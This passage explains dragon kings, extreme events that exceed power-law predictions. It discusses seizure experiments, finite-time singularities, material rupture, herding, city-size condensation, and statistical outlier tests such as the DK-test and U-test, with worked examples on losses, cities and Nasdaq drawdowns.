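Osorio and colleagues had first compared earthquakes with 16,032 seizures detected in 60 people with drug-resistant epilepsy. An algorithm registered a seizure when a measure of the brain's electrical activity crossed a threshold. They defined a seizure's energy as its peak intensity multiplied by its duration. These energies followed a power law with an α of about 2/3, the same as for earthquakes. They did not regard this as proof of a common mechanism, because many mechanisms produce power laws. They therefore made a further prediction,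 that strong coupling would produce seizures of a typical size at fairly regular intervals. To test this, they gave rats a steady concentration of the convulsant 3-mercaptopropionic acid.

According to Sornette, the seizure energies of 9 rats on a relatively low dose followed a power law. In another 19 rats, which received the highest dose they could survive, seizure energies followed a power law over about two orders of magnitude and then formed a hump of large seizures. The distribution of intervals between the starts of successive seizures peaked at about 13 seconds, and the seizure rate before and after any given seizure rose and fell at regular intervals. This timing is important evidence for synchronization, which should produce a rhythm, because an excess of large seizures could arise in other ways.

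The result supports the phase diagram more strongly than a curve fitted afterwards would, because Osorio and colleagues derived the prediction from models of other systems and then intervened. However, they used the dose as a proxy for coupling, which they did not measure directly, and a convulsant may change other properties of the brain. They tested only two dose levels, in separate groups of animals, so the experiment cannot locate the boundary between the two regimes. It also did not explore the diagram's second axis, as Sornette acknowledges. *Epileptic seizures* (2010), by Osorio, Frei and colleagues, accordingly concludes only that moderate increases in coupling lead to a power law and marked increases to a power law with characteristic sizes.

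The hump also lacks a strong statistical basis. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant*, a review of the field, notes that researchers confirmed such humps in seizure data by eye. The large seizures were also very frequent in the high-dose rats, whereas the dragon kings of most practical concern are rare.

Later experiments by other groups support the general pattern. Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015), in *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, recorded bursts of neural activity in 13 anesthetized rats and used drugs to alter inhibition, the signals neurons use to restrain one another. Strengthening inhibition tended to leave only small bursts, while weakening it often gave a distribution with two humps, one of small bursts and one of large. Between these extremes, burst sizes came close to a power law with α = 1/2, the value for a branching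 process at R = 1. But the state of the cortex varied widely even under the same drug condition, so inhibition was not the only influence.

Burrows, Diana and colleagues (2023), in *Microscale Neuronal Activity Collectively Drives Chaotic and Inflexible Dynamics at the Macroscale*, came closer to observing the mechanism. They imaged about 10,000 neurons in each of 10 zebrafish larvae for half an hour without drugs, then for half an hour at each of two doses of another convulsant. The cascades of activity were larger at both doses, and a bump appeared in the tail at the higher dose. Every animal went through all three conditions, so differences between animals cannot explain the change, but the doses always came in the same order.

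Burrows and colleagues also estimated the branching ratio. In short recordings it rose from 0.94 without the drug to 1.05 at the start of a seizure, which would mean that activity had crossed the threshold for runaway growth. With a second method, designed to account for unobserved neurons, it rose from 0.96 to 0.98, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that the direction of the change relative to the threshold remained unclear, so the cause of the largest bursts' size is less well established than the size itself.

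A branching model with R above 1 also does not explain how the bursts end. In most earlier models of this regime, nearly all neurons remain active indefinitely, but Gautam and colleagues observed large bursts separated by near silence. Their model reproduced this only when they made neurons less likely to fire after a lot of recent activity. Repeated dragon kings therefore seem to require both an amplifier and a process that shuts it off and lets the system recharge.

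### Growth that reaches infinity in a finite time

Positive feedback can produce an extreme event even without a network of separate parts. Let X be a quantity whose growth depends on its own size:

dX/dt = aX^(1+δ).

When δ = 0, X grows at a constant percentage rate, which gives ordinary exponential growth. When δ is positive, the percentage rate is aX^δ, so it rises as X rises. Dividing both sides by X^(1+δ) and integrating from a starting value X₀ gives

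X₀^(-δ) − X^(-δ) = aδt.

The left side can never exceed X₀^(-δ), because X^(-δ) stays above zero. X therefore becomes infinite when aδt reaches that value, at the critical time

t_c = 1/(aδX₀^δ).

Before then, X = X₀(1 − t/t_c)^(-1/δ). With a = 0.1, δ = 1 and X₀ = 1, the critical time is 10.

| Time | X when δ = 1 | X when δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 2.7 |
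| 10 | infinite | 2.7 |

The first doubling takes 5 units of time, the second takes 2.5 and the third 1.25. The intervals never add up to more than 10, however many doublings there are, so X grows without limit as t approaches 10. This behavior is called a finite-time singularity. For most of the period the growth looks unremarkable. At t = 2, X is 1.25, while ordinary exponential growth would give 1.22.

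No real quantity becomes infinite. Near the critical time, other forces take over or the system reaches the limit of its size, and according to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, extreme events replace the singularity. The equation indicates when steady growth must break down, but not how large the resulting event will be or what form it will take. Yukalov and colleagues, whose work Sornette and Ouillon review, studied populations that, after a delay, damage the resources they depend on. Depending on the feedback, their equations lead either to a boom followed by a crash or to extinction in a finite time.

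The review lists many possible positive feedbacks. For example, melting Arctic ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb more heat, and withdrawals from a bank frighten other customers into withdrawing too. But positive feedback does not guarantee a singularity, since it can also produce exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate stays constant. For a singularity, that rate has to rise as the quantity grows, and showing this requires data on how fast the quantity grew at different sizes.

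### The final rupture of a material

A bar under a constant pull shows where such a rising growth rate could come from. Let F be the force and A the cross-section that still carries it, so the stress is F/A. Damage reduces the cross-section, which raises the stress, which speeds up the damage. The review describes the process by

dA/dt = −(F/A)^n,

with a positive exponent n. Rewritten for the stress, this is the growth equation above, with δ = n + 1 and a = 1/F. The cross-section shrinks in proportion to (t_c − t)^(1/(n+1)) and reaches zero at t_c. If n = 3, the bar has lost only 16% of its cross-section halfway through its life and 44% after nine-tenths of it. More than half of the loss happens in the last tenth.

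The equation treats the bar as uniform. In a real material, many small cracks form and merge, and each sends out a pulse of sound that sensors can record. Sornette reports on experiments by Nechad and colleagues, who held composite materials under constant stress. The energies of the pulses followed a power law whose shape stayed much the same throughout a sample's life. The final rupture released many times more energy than any earlier pulse. In similar experiments on rock by Lei, which Sornette and Ouillon review, the final rupture was much larger than one would predict from the small cracks before or after it.

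Lei identifies two reasons why some cracks in rock grow far larger than the rest. First, the rate of cracking accelerates towards a singularity, so that many small cracks join into one. Second, rock has irregularities on several scales, from grains upwards. A crack that breaks through the obstacles at one scale can continue to the next, and beyond a certain size it is hard to stop. Both processes are stronger near the end of the cracking than earlier on, as the definition of a dragon king requires.

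Rupture is probably the clearest physical case, since experimenters can repeat it, record the smaller events and observe the acceleration. However, Sornette's plot marks the final rupture with an arrow and does not place it on the same scale as the pulses, so the plot illustrates the gap between them but does not quantify it. The final rupture also ends the sample's life and happens only once per sample, so it is less surprising for it to exceed every earlier crack than for one flood to exceed every other flood on the same river.

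The gap also depends on the material. Amitrano's numerical model, from the same review, divides a rock sample into cells that fail at random strengths. When internal friction is low, the sample deforms gradually. As friction increases, it becomes more brittle and abnormally large events appear. At a friction of 0.5, within the normal range for rocks in the Earth's crust, all events except the final rupture follow a power law. Amitrano suggests this may be why exceptionally large earthquakes appear in some data sets and not others, a question on which seismologists still disagree.

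Failure can also begin when control breaks down. In experiments, Cabrera and Milton studied people balancing a stick on a fingertip, a task in which human reaction time makes each correction slightly late. Most movements followed a power law, but those at the start of a fall had a typical maximum size. Sornette and Ouillon suggest that these are dragon kings because a person probably switches to a different kind of control when the swings become large, though this switch is still a conjecture.

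### Herding and condensation

People can synchronize without any physical connection if they follow the same rule. In a minority game, players repeatedly choose between two actions, such as buying and selling, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few strategies for choosing based on recent results and uses whichever has worked best. Sornette and Ouillon describe a version, studied by Johnson and Tivnan, in which players can also stay out, so the number of active players changes.

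When there are more players than strategies, many players hold the same strategy. If it starts to win, they all begin using it at about the same time. If 1,000 players each decided whether to buy or sell by tossing a coin, the numbers of buyers and sellers would typically differ by about 30. If 300 of them followed the same strategy instead, the difference would be about 300. The strategy then stops winning, because its many users end up in the majority, and the majority loses.

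Johnson and Tivnan found that the game becomes more predictable during these extreme movements because the number of active players and the imbalance between buyers and sellers become closely related. In this model, the mechanism thus meets both halves of the definition of a dragon king. Real traders, however, have far more strategies and can see and copy each other. To find the mechanism in a real market, researchers would need to know which traders were following the same rule before the price moved.

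Condensation produces one oversized member of a population, such as a giant city, whereas herding produces an oversized movement. One simple way it can arise depends, as in the growth equation, on whether growth is proportional or faster. In a simple model of scientific citations, the counts follow a power law if papers attract new citations in proportion to the number they already have. If the attraction increases faster than that, a few papers end up with a fixed share of all citations, however many papers there are.

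Yukalov and Sornette developed a related theory for cities. They divide a population among cities as physicists divide particles among energy levels, and one parameter sets how much more attractive the higher-ranked cities are. Below a critical value, city sizes follow a power law with α close to 1. Above it, a substantial fraction of the population gathers in the largest city, while the others still follow the power law. The same mathematics describes a Bose-Einstein condensate, in which a large share of the particles in a very cold gas drop into the lowest energy state. At still higher critical values, the second city separates from the rest, and then the third.

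The theory explains how Paris could lie above the curve while other French cities remain on it, but there is not yet evidence that this is what happened. Confirming it would require measuring the attraction of large cities by other means, for instance from migration records, and finding it above the critical value in France and below it in Germany. Without such a measurement, the parameter is only another way of expressing how far the largest city lies above the rest.

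## Statistical tests for events above the fitted tail

Synchronization, runaway growth and condensation all predict events that stand above the tail of the smaller ones. To look for such events in real records, statisticians start from a null model, which here assumes that every event follows a single power law. They then calculate a p-value, the probability that the null model would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A small p-value is evidence against the null model, but it is not the probability that an event is a dragon king. It also addresses only the statistical half of the definition, because a test of event sizes cannot identify an amplifier.

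### From a Pareto tail to an exponential one

Nearly all the tests begin by taking logarithms. If sizes X follow a power law above a threshold u, let x = ln(X/u). The probability that x exceeds t is then the probability that X exceeds u × e^t, which is

P(x > t) = exp(−αt).

This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The exponent α only sets the scale, so a ratio of two sums of x values does not depend on it. The distribution is also memoryless, which means that the amounts by which events exceed any level have the same exponential distribution.

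The transformation lets analysts of disasters use older outlier tests for exponential samples. Wheatley and Sornette note that statisticians developed these tests mainly for reliability engineering, where the data are things like component lifetimes.

Taking logarithms also provides a quick check of the null model. In a Pareto tail, the logarithm of event size divided by the threshold follows an exponential distribution, so the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean is 1 at every threshold. A lognormal distribution, the usual alternative to the power law, gives a ratio below 1. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) uses this ratio to test claims about the distances people travel.

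### The DK-test

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, designed the DK-test to detect even one dragon king among a few tens of events. It takes five steps:

1. Choose a threshold u, keep the n events above it and order their logarithms from the largest, x₁, to the smallest, xₙ.
2. Calculate the spacing between each logarithm and the next one down. For the smallest event, use its distance from zero.
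3. Multiply each spacing by its rank, so that zₖ = k(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) and zₙ = nxₙ.
4. Choose the number of suspects, r, and divide the average of the first r weighted spacings by the average of the others:

   T = [(z₁ + … + z_r)/r] / [(z_(r+1) + … + zₙ)/(n − r)].

5. Look up the probability that an F distribution with (2r, 2(n − r)) degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is the p-value.

Spacings naturally widen towards the top of the sample, and the weights in step 3 correct for this. Above the event of rank k + 1 there are k larger events, each exceeding it by an exponential amount with mean 1/α. The spacing is the smallest of these k amounts, and its mean is 1/(kα) because any of the k events could be the lowest. Multiplying by k brings the mean back to 1/α. If the null model holds, the weighted spacings are therefore independent draws from the same exponential distribution.

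Each of these draws is a standard exponential number divided by α, so α cancels in the ratio T. The F distribution describes the ratio of two independent averages of this kind. It has 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom because twice a standard exponential number follows a chi-squared distribution with two. (Wheatley and Sornette print T as a ratio of sums. Anyone using their version has to multiply by (n − r)/r before consulting the F distribution.)

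With one suspect there is a simple formula, because the weighted spacings add up to the sum of the logarithms:

p = (1 − ln(X₁/X₂) / Σ ln(Xᵢ/u))^(n−1).

The denominator of T also equals 1/α̂, where α̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate of α when the suspects count only as events of unknown size above the rest. For one suspect, T is therefore α̂ × ln(X₁/X₂). A heavier tail has a smaller α̂, so the same ratio X₁/X₂ gives a smaller T and is less surprising.

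A value of T well below 1 suggests a negative dragon king, since the largest events are closer together than the power law predicts. Pisarenko and Sornette treat p-values above 0.90 as evidence of negative dragon kings and p-values below 0.10 as evidence of dragon kings. They also suggest using only the largest 20 or 30 events, because the weights for lower ranks magnify small errors in the data.

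### Ten invented losses

Suppose a record contains these ten losses above a threshold of 1, in millions of dollars.

| Rank | Loss | Logarithm | Weighted spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.48 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.08 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.79 | 2.03 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.39 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.63 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.59 | 2.93 |
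| 10 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 2.62 |

The largest of the ten losses is 50 times the second and makes up 94% of the total. But its weighted spacing is only 2.1 times the average of the others. The p-value is about 0.15, meaning that a pure power law would produce a ratio at least this large in roughly one sample in seven.

The p-value would reach 0.05 only if the largest loss were about 700 times the second-largest, or $14 billion. The required ratio is this large because the other nine losses are widely spread, with an estimated α of 0.54. If those nine losses were replaced by their square roots, α would double, and a largest loss 50 times the second-largest would give a p-value of 0.03.

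The small sample raises the p-value only slightly. The p-value would be 0.12 if α were known to be exactly 0.54, and estimating α from nine events increases it to 0.15.

### The U-test

Pisarenko and Sornette's DK-test measures the gap between the suspected dragon kings and the next-largest event. Their U-test measures how high each event lies relative to the fitted line.

The analyst picks a threshold and a number of suspects r, then estimates α from the remaining events with the formula behind the denominator of T. The fitted law gives each event a probability q that a single draw would exceed it. For the event of rank k, the p-value is the probability that at least k of n draws would do so. For the largest event this is

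p = 1 − (1 − q)^n, with q = (X₁/u)^(-α̂).

For the $1 billion loss above, q is 0.024 and p is 0.21, so the U-test does not flag it either. The formula treats the estimate of α as exact, so its p-values are only approximate in small samples. But it gives a separate p-value for every event, which can show where in the ranking the fit is poor.

In both tests, Pisarenko and Sornette chose the threshold and the number of suspects largely by looking at the plot. Because these choices depend on the data, p-values below 0.10 will occur more than 10% of the time even when the null model is true.

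The result can also depend on which events are used to fit the null model. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, use a related test based on the binomial distribution of the number of events below any given size. They draw a confidence band around the fitted curve and count events outside it as outliers. Sornette and Ouillon report the results for insurance claims from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. When Janczura and Weron fitted the curve to the upper tail, as they prefer, Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of 11 September 2001 all lay within the band. The two largest claims became outliers when they fitted a power law to the whole data set, but this may only mean that the tail is heavier than the body.

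### Masking and swamping

A test for a single outlier can miss it when there is a second outlier of similar size, a failure called masking. Suppose the largest of the ten losses were 5,000 instead of 1,000. The DK-test would give it a p-value of 0.075. If the second-largest loss were also 4,500 instead of 20, the two losses together would look even less like the rest, but the p-value for the largest would rise to 0.97 because the gap between them is tiny. Testing both losses together gives a p-value of 0.05.

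The opposite error, swamping, occurs when a true outlier makes an ordinary event look like an outlier too. If the largest loss were 100,000 and the second largest were again 20, testing the two as a pair would give a p-value of 0.09. An analyst working at the 10% level would then call both outliers, although the loss of 20 is ordinary.

A block test takes a fixed number of suspected outliers and accepts or rejects all of them together. It is powerful when the number is right, but prone to masking when the number is too low and to swamping when it is too high. Wheatley and Sornette consider masking the worse error because it can prevent a researcher from discovering anything. They also consider the DK-test highly vulnerable to both errors because it relies on gaps between neighbouring events.

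### Robust sums

Wheatley and Sornette propose two statistics that use the logarithms themselves instead of the gaps. Both divide by a sum that leaves out the m largest events, where m is the largest number of outliers the analyst thinks possible:

- The max-robust-sum, for the event of rank j, is x_j / (x_(m+1) + … + xₙ).
- The sum-robust-sum, for r suspects together, is (x₁ + … + x_r) / (x_(m+1) + … + xₙ).

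Older versions of both statistics include the suspected outliers in the denominator, so a second outlier enlarges the sum and hides the first. Leaving the top m events out of the denominator prevents this but makes the reference sample smaller.

As in the DK-test, α cancels, so the same table of critical values works for every power law. Wheatley and Sornette computed their table from 50,000 samples simulated under the null model. A follow-up paper by Sornette and Wei (2026) derives the distributions analytically.

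The ten losses with 5,000 and 4,500 at the top show how much the choice of statistic matters.

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| DK-test, largest loss only | 0.97 |
| Largest logarithm over the sum of all ten | 0.35 |
| Max-robust-sum for the largest, m = 2 | 0.19 |
| Sum-robust-sum for both, m = 2 | 0.08 |
| DK-test, both losses | 0.05 |

Using a robust test helps, but the number of suspected outliers tested matters more. Both tests that treat the two losses as a pair give p-values below 0.10, while every test of the largest loss alone gives a p-value above 0.10.

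### Testing inward and outward

Sequential tests do not require the analyst to fix the number of outliers in advance. An inward test starts with the largest event. If the test rejects the null model, the analyst counts that event as an outlier and tests the next largest, stopping at the first event that passes. The number of rejections is the estimated number of outliers.

In an outward test, the analyst sets a maximum number of outliers, r, removes the r − 1 largest events and tests the event of rank r against those below it. If the test rejects the null model, that event and all larger ones count as outliers. If not, the analyst moves up one rank and repeats the test.

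For the losses of 5,000 and 4,500, the two directions lead to different conclusions. An inward test at the 10% level, using the max-robust-sum, stops at the first step with a p-value of 0.19 and finds no outliers. An outward test with r = 2 first sets aside the 5,000 and compares the 4,500 with the eight small losses and itself. The p-value is 0.02, so both losses are outliers.

The outward test, however, needs a stricter significance level for each of its r tests, because it rejects the null model if any one of them does. Wheatley and Sornette found that, with 50 events and up to ten suspected outliers, each test had to use a level of about 1.8% to keep the overall false alarm rate at 10%. The inward test needs no such correction. It stops if its first test does not reject the null model, so it can raise a false alarm only if that first test does.

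Statisticians had largely abandoned inward testing because of masking. Wheatley and Sornette argue that the robust denominator makes it competitive again, and it is easy to run. In *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings*, Li and Sornette (2025) apply it to earthquake magnitudes, which are already logarithmic and need no transformation. They find the magnitude at which a record begins to depart from the fitted line, treat the r earthquakes above it as suspected outliers and set m equal to r. They then estimate the slope from the earthquakes below that point and simulate 10,000 records with the same slope. The p-value is the share of simulated records with a larger max-robust-sum than the real record. They test inward at the 5% level, then confirm the result with a block test of all the earthquakes identified.

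This procedure improves on visual inspection by using a rule to select suspected dragon kings, but it still selects them from the data it then tests. The p-value would be exact only if each simulated record went through the same search for a departure point.

Another approach, from outside Sornette's group, starts with the estimate of α. Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2018), in *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers*, modify Hill's estimator to ignore some of the largest events. The data determine how many to ignore, and that number is an estimate of the number of outliers. The method recovered the correct number in the Condroz data set, which other researchers had already examined.

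### A mixture model for clusters

If several suspects have similar sizes, an analyst can model them as a second population. Wheatley and Sornette describe the logarithms with the density

f(x) = π α exp(−αx) + (1 − π) φ(x; μ, σ),

where φ is a bell curve with centre μ and width σ. A share π of events comes from the exponential tail and the rest from the cluster. The expected number of outliers is then n(1 − π). (Their paper gives it as nπ, which would be the number of ordinary events.)

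The fitting procedure assigns each event a probability of belonging to the cluster, re-estimates the parameters with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. A likelihood ratio test compares the fitted mixture with a pure exponential to obtain a p-value. Unlike the sequential tests, the model also gives each event a probability of being an outlier.

A separate population is close to the definition of dragon kings, and the hump of large seizures in Osorio's high-dose rats roughly resembles one. But a cluster of outliers can also result from how researchers assemble a record. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* points out that whether earthquake outliers occur singly or in clusters depends largely on the area and period chosen.

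### How often the tests work

Wheatley and Sornette compared the methods on simulated samples of 50 events with α = 1. They allowed for up to ten outliers, tested at the 10% significance level and repeated each case 5,000 times. The percentages show how often each method rejected the null model.

| Outliers added | Inward, robust | Outward | Mixture model | Block test with the true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
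| None | 10% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| One, about 1,100 times the threshold | 64% | 30% | 9% | 69% |
| Cluster of five, each about 150 times the threshold | 4% | 91% | 95% | 38% |
| Five, widely spread above the rest | 95% | 96% | 63% | 98% |

The inward test detected the single outlier more than twice as often as the outward test did, and nearly as often as a block test that was given the number of outliers in advance. But it detected the cluster less often than it raised false alarms.

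The inward test fails because it stops at the largest event, which is not surprising by itself. In a sample of 50 with α = 1, the power law predicts 0.34 events above 150 times the threshold, so five are very surprising, but the chance of at least one is nearly 30%. The robust denominator makes the problem slightly worse. Leaving out the top ten events removes only five ordinary ones, instead of the ten it would remove in a sample without outliers, so the remaining sum is larger than the null model predicts.

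In samples with no outliers, inward tests that rejected the null model typically flagged one event, while outward tests that did so typically flagged six. The mixture model's false alarm rate was 14%, above the intended 10%, and rose to 16% in samples of 30 or 15 events.

Small samples greatly reduce the chance of detecting an outlier. In a sample of 15 events, the largest is typically 15 times the threshold. Even when a single outlier was about 55 times the threshold, the inward test found it only 30% of the time, and the block test did no better. Failing to find a dragon king in a short accident record is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

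Wheatley and Sornette advise using the inward test when the suspected outliers are single or dispersed, and the mixture model when they form a cluster. Choosing the test this way is safe only when theory or earlier data, rather than a plot of the sample, suggest which pattern to expect.

They also propose a rule to guard against trying many thresholds and reporting only the best result. Single rejections are common under the null model, but long runs of them are rare. For samples of 10 to 100 events, they suggest repeating the test as the sample shrinks and requiring about n/10 rejections in a row, or five consecutive thresholds for 50 events. They describe the rule as rough, and it comes from simulations in which the null model was correct. If the null model is wrong, the test can produce long runs of false rejections.

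*Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (2014) introduced a generalized DK-test. Wheatley and Sornette found an error in the distribution the test uses to calculate p-values and reanalyzed the market data with the inward test.

### London, Moscow and Paris

Cities are convenient for trying out the tests because their populations are easy to obtain. Pisarenko and Sornette examined cities in 13 countries, using each country's own definition of the term.

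Great Britain had 194 cities with more than 50,300 inhabitants in 2008. Without London, the fitted α is 1.50. By Newman's shortcut, the largest city in a sample of this size would then typically have about 1.7 million inhabitants, but London had 7.6 million. The U-test nevertheless gives a p-value of 0.098, only just under the 10% level. In the DK-test, London stands out only when the gap below it is compared with at least five of the spacings that follow.

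Pisarenko and Sornette also analyzed agglomerations, which include the continuously built-up suburbs around a city. These are some of their results.

| Places compared | α | Smallest U-test p-value in the top ten | DK-test below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cities | 1.50 | 0.098 | London |
| Russian cities | 1.56 | 0.21 | Moscow and St Petersburg |
| US cities | 1.41 | 0.40 | none |
| German cities, largest 55 | 1.32 | 0.43 | none |
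| German cities, largest 15 | 4.54 | 0.0006 | the top four |
| French cities | 1.84 | 0.12 | none |
| French agglomerations | 1.33 | 0.14 | Paris |
| British agglomerations | 0.98 | 0.52 | none |

The two tests disagree on Russian cities. Moscow is not implausibly large for a power law with α = 1.56, so the U-test does not detect it. The cities just below Moscow and St Petersburg are close together in size, so the gap above them is comparatively wide, and the DK-test detects the pair. Pisarenko and Sornette acknowledge that the Russian plot curves downward almost to its end and that a lognormal might fit better. In that case the DK-test would not apply.

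The German results show that the choice of threshold affects which cities count as dragon kings. Among the 55 largest cities, Berlin does not stand out. If the sample starts at the fifteenth city, the fit covers a steep stretch of the plot with an α of 4.54, and the four largest cities all count as dragon kings. The same happens with American agglomerations, where the DK-test finds no dragon kings among the largest 39 but picks out New York, Los Angeles and Chicago among the largest 14. Pisarenko and Sornette conclude that it may be best to define a dragon king relative to a stated number of smaller events. This makes the results easier to compare, but it also means accepting that the same city can be a dragon king in one sample and not in a larger one.

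The result depends as much on how a city is defined. Adding suburbs raises London's population only from 7.6 to 8.3 million, but it lowers α among British places from 1.50 to 0.98, and London no longer stands out. Conversely, the city proper of Paris is narrowly classed as ordinary, while the agglomeration stands out with a DK-test p-value of 0.007. The contrast between centralized Britain and decentralized Germany therefore gives only weak support to the idea that centralized government creates dragon kings.

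Some positive results are also likely by chance. If all 13 countries followed pure power laws, a test at the 10% level would flag 1.3 of them on average. Among cities proper, the U-test flagged one country and the DK-test flagged two, even though Pisarenko and Sornette tried several comparison lengths for each.

London holds up better in Wheatley and Sornette's later analysis of 14 countries. They used the sum-robust-sum and varied the sample from the 6 to the 35 largest cities. London's p-value stayed between 0.001 and 0.05 throughout, which easily satisfies their rule about consecutive rejections. The evidence elsewhere was weaker:

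- For the city of Paris, p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.2. For its agglomeration they ranged from 0.02 to 0.15, using up to 25 places.
- Moscow and St Petersburg together averaged 0.09.
- Mexico City was below 0.10 only in samples of fewer than 20 cities, and Jakarta only in samples of 10 or fewer.

The plot for Indonesian cities bends, and Jakarta no longer registers as an outlier in larger samples, which Wheatley and Sornette attribute to a threshold set too low. But it may equally be that Jakarta stands out only when compared with the few cities closest to it in size, and the p-values alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

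## Why a very large event may not be a dragon king

People usually suspect a dragon king because one event is much larger than the next. Under a power law, the probability that the largest event is more than k times the size of the second largest is

P(X₁/X₂ > k) = k^(-α).

The formula follows from the memoryless property of the logarithms of the event sizes. The logarithm of the largest event exceeds that of the second largest by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1/α, and this amount is greater than ln k with probability exp(−α ln k) = k^(-α). The formula does not depend on the number of events, so a longer record typically has a larger maximum but is no more or less likely to have a wide gap between its two largest events.

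| α | Median gap | Chance of a tenfold gap | Gap with a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 28% | 230 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10% | 20 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1% | 4.5 times |

The same gap can therefore be common in one field and rare in another. With Sornette's α of about 0.4 for wars, the largest war would be more than ten times the size of the second largest in 40% of records. With an α of 3 for daily changes in the Dow Jones, the chance of a gap that large is one in a thousand.

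In *Extreme events and predictability of catastrophic failure in composite materials* (2012), which concentrates on sampling effects, Main and Naylor warn that gaps in size between events can create illusory dragon kings. According to Sornette and Ouillon, Main and Naylor object both to identifying dragon kings by such gaps and to comparing the largest events with a trend extrapolated from smaller ones. The DK-test addresses the first problem by calculating how often chance would produce the gap.

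A gap of a given size is stronger evidence of a dragon king when it falls lower in the ranking. Under a power law, the probability that the event of rank r is more than k times as large as the next is k^(-rα), because Pisarenko and Sornette's spacings shrink in proportion to rank. With α = 1, a gap of at least tenfold has a 10% chance of occurring below the largest event and a 0.1% chance of occurring below the third largest.

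Logarithmic plots can also make a large event look anomalous. Suppose a fitted power law predicts 0.1 events in some range of large sizes. The actual count must be a whole number, so if it is zero, no point appears on the plot, and if it is one, the point is at ten times the predicted value. Every point that appears in this range therefore looks like an excess. A symmetric 95% interval around 0.1, based on the normal distribution, ends at about 0.7, so even a single event falls outside it and seems anomalous. But the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives a 9.5% chance of at least one. Naylor, Greenhough and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical evaluation of characteristic earthquakes in the frequency-magnitude distributions of Sumatra*, recommend Poisson intervals and simulation for this reason.

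### The wrong null model

The gap formula assumes a power law, and a test that assumes the wrong distribution can raise many false alarms. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 values with no outliers. They drew the values from a stretched exponential but tested them as if they were exponential, the distribution that the logarithms of power-law data follow. When the exponent c of the stretched exponential was about 0.6, tests for three outliers at the 10% significance level had false alarm rates between 30% and 50%, depending on the test.

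Large values are more common in a stretched exponential distribution with c = 0.6 than in an exponential one. By Newman's shortcut, the largest of 30 values is typically 5.1 times the mean in the stretched exponential, compared with 3.4 times in the exponential, even without a special mechanism.

An analyst may not notice the mistake before testing for outliers. When Wheatley and Sornette compared the two distributions with a likelihood ratio test, the test failed to reject the exponential about half the time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a general check of fit, was even less sensitive. A null model that passes a test of fit on 30 events may therefore still be badly wrong about the largest events.

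One remedy is to repeat the outlier test with several null models, including one with the heaviest tail that the smaller events allow. Another is to use only the upper tail, where the threshold theorem gives some reason to expect a particular shape. Neither fully solves the problem, because the preferred model can change as new events occur. *Convergence of the frequency-size distribution of global earthquakes* (Bell, Naylor and Main, 2013) reports that in the periods between the largest earthquakes, the preferred model gradually shifts towards the tapered power law. It suggests that the global record combines many regions with different upper limits, many of which have not yet had their largest earthquake.

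### The dispute over Nasdaq drawdowns

The choice of events used to fit the null model matters as much as the choice of formula. In the clearest example, Johansen and Sornette found outliers among drawdowns of the Nasdaq index, while Janczura and Weron found none in almost the same data.

The test in Janczura and Weron's *Black swans or dragon kings?* compares the fitted and observed share of events above each size. If the null model gives a probability q that an event exceeds x, the observed share in a sample of n events should average q, with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). For large samples, a 95% interval is therefore

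q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

An event is a candidate dragon king if the observed share at its size lies above the interval. Janczura and Weron prefer to fit the null model to events between the top 10% and the top 1%. They leave out the top 1% because their fitting method, least squares, is sensitive to outliers.

They collected 7,661 daily closing values of the Nasdaq from February 1971 to May 2000, which gave 1,543 drawdowns. When they fitted a stretched exponential to all the drawdowns, as Johansen and Sornette had done, they obtained nearly the same curve, with c = 0.81. Almost all of the largest 10% of drawdowns deviated significantly from it. But when they fitted the same type of curve only to the drawdowns between the top 10% and the top 1%, even the largest drawdown was not an outlier. They concluded that whether a drawdown counts as a dragon king depends on the model, and that a distribution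 with a heavier tail would describe the drawdowns better.

Sornette and Ouillon accept both results but interpret them differently. They argue that the largest 10% of drawdowns form a homogeneous group, so a test within that group will find no outliers. In their view, the whole-sample fit shows two regimes, one for the smallest 90% and another with a heavier tail for the rest. They attribute the second regime to other mechanisms and call its members dragon kings.

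A curve fitted within a group can't show whether the whole group differs from smaller events. But if one curve fails to fit the whole sample, that does not show that there are two mechanisms, because a single distribution of another shape would also depart from the curve. In simulations that demonstrate this, Janczura and Weron generated 10,000 samples of 1,000 events from a single distribution and counted how often the fourth-largest event fell outside the 90% interval. With a correct null model and a good fit, this should happen in about 10% of samples.

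| True distribution | Null model | Fitted to the top 10%–1% | Fitted to the top 25%–2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Power law | 4% | 11% |
| Pareto | Stretched exponential | 58% | 98% |
| Stretched exponential | Stretched exponential | 11% | 14% |
| Stretched exponential | Power law | 20% | 91% |

The second row resembles the Nasdaq dispute. If drawdowns have a power-law tail, a stretched exponential fitted mostly to the smaller ones will almost always make the largest look like outliers. More data does not help when the null model is wrong. With 5,000 events instead of 1,000, the 20% in the bottom row rises to 99%.

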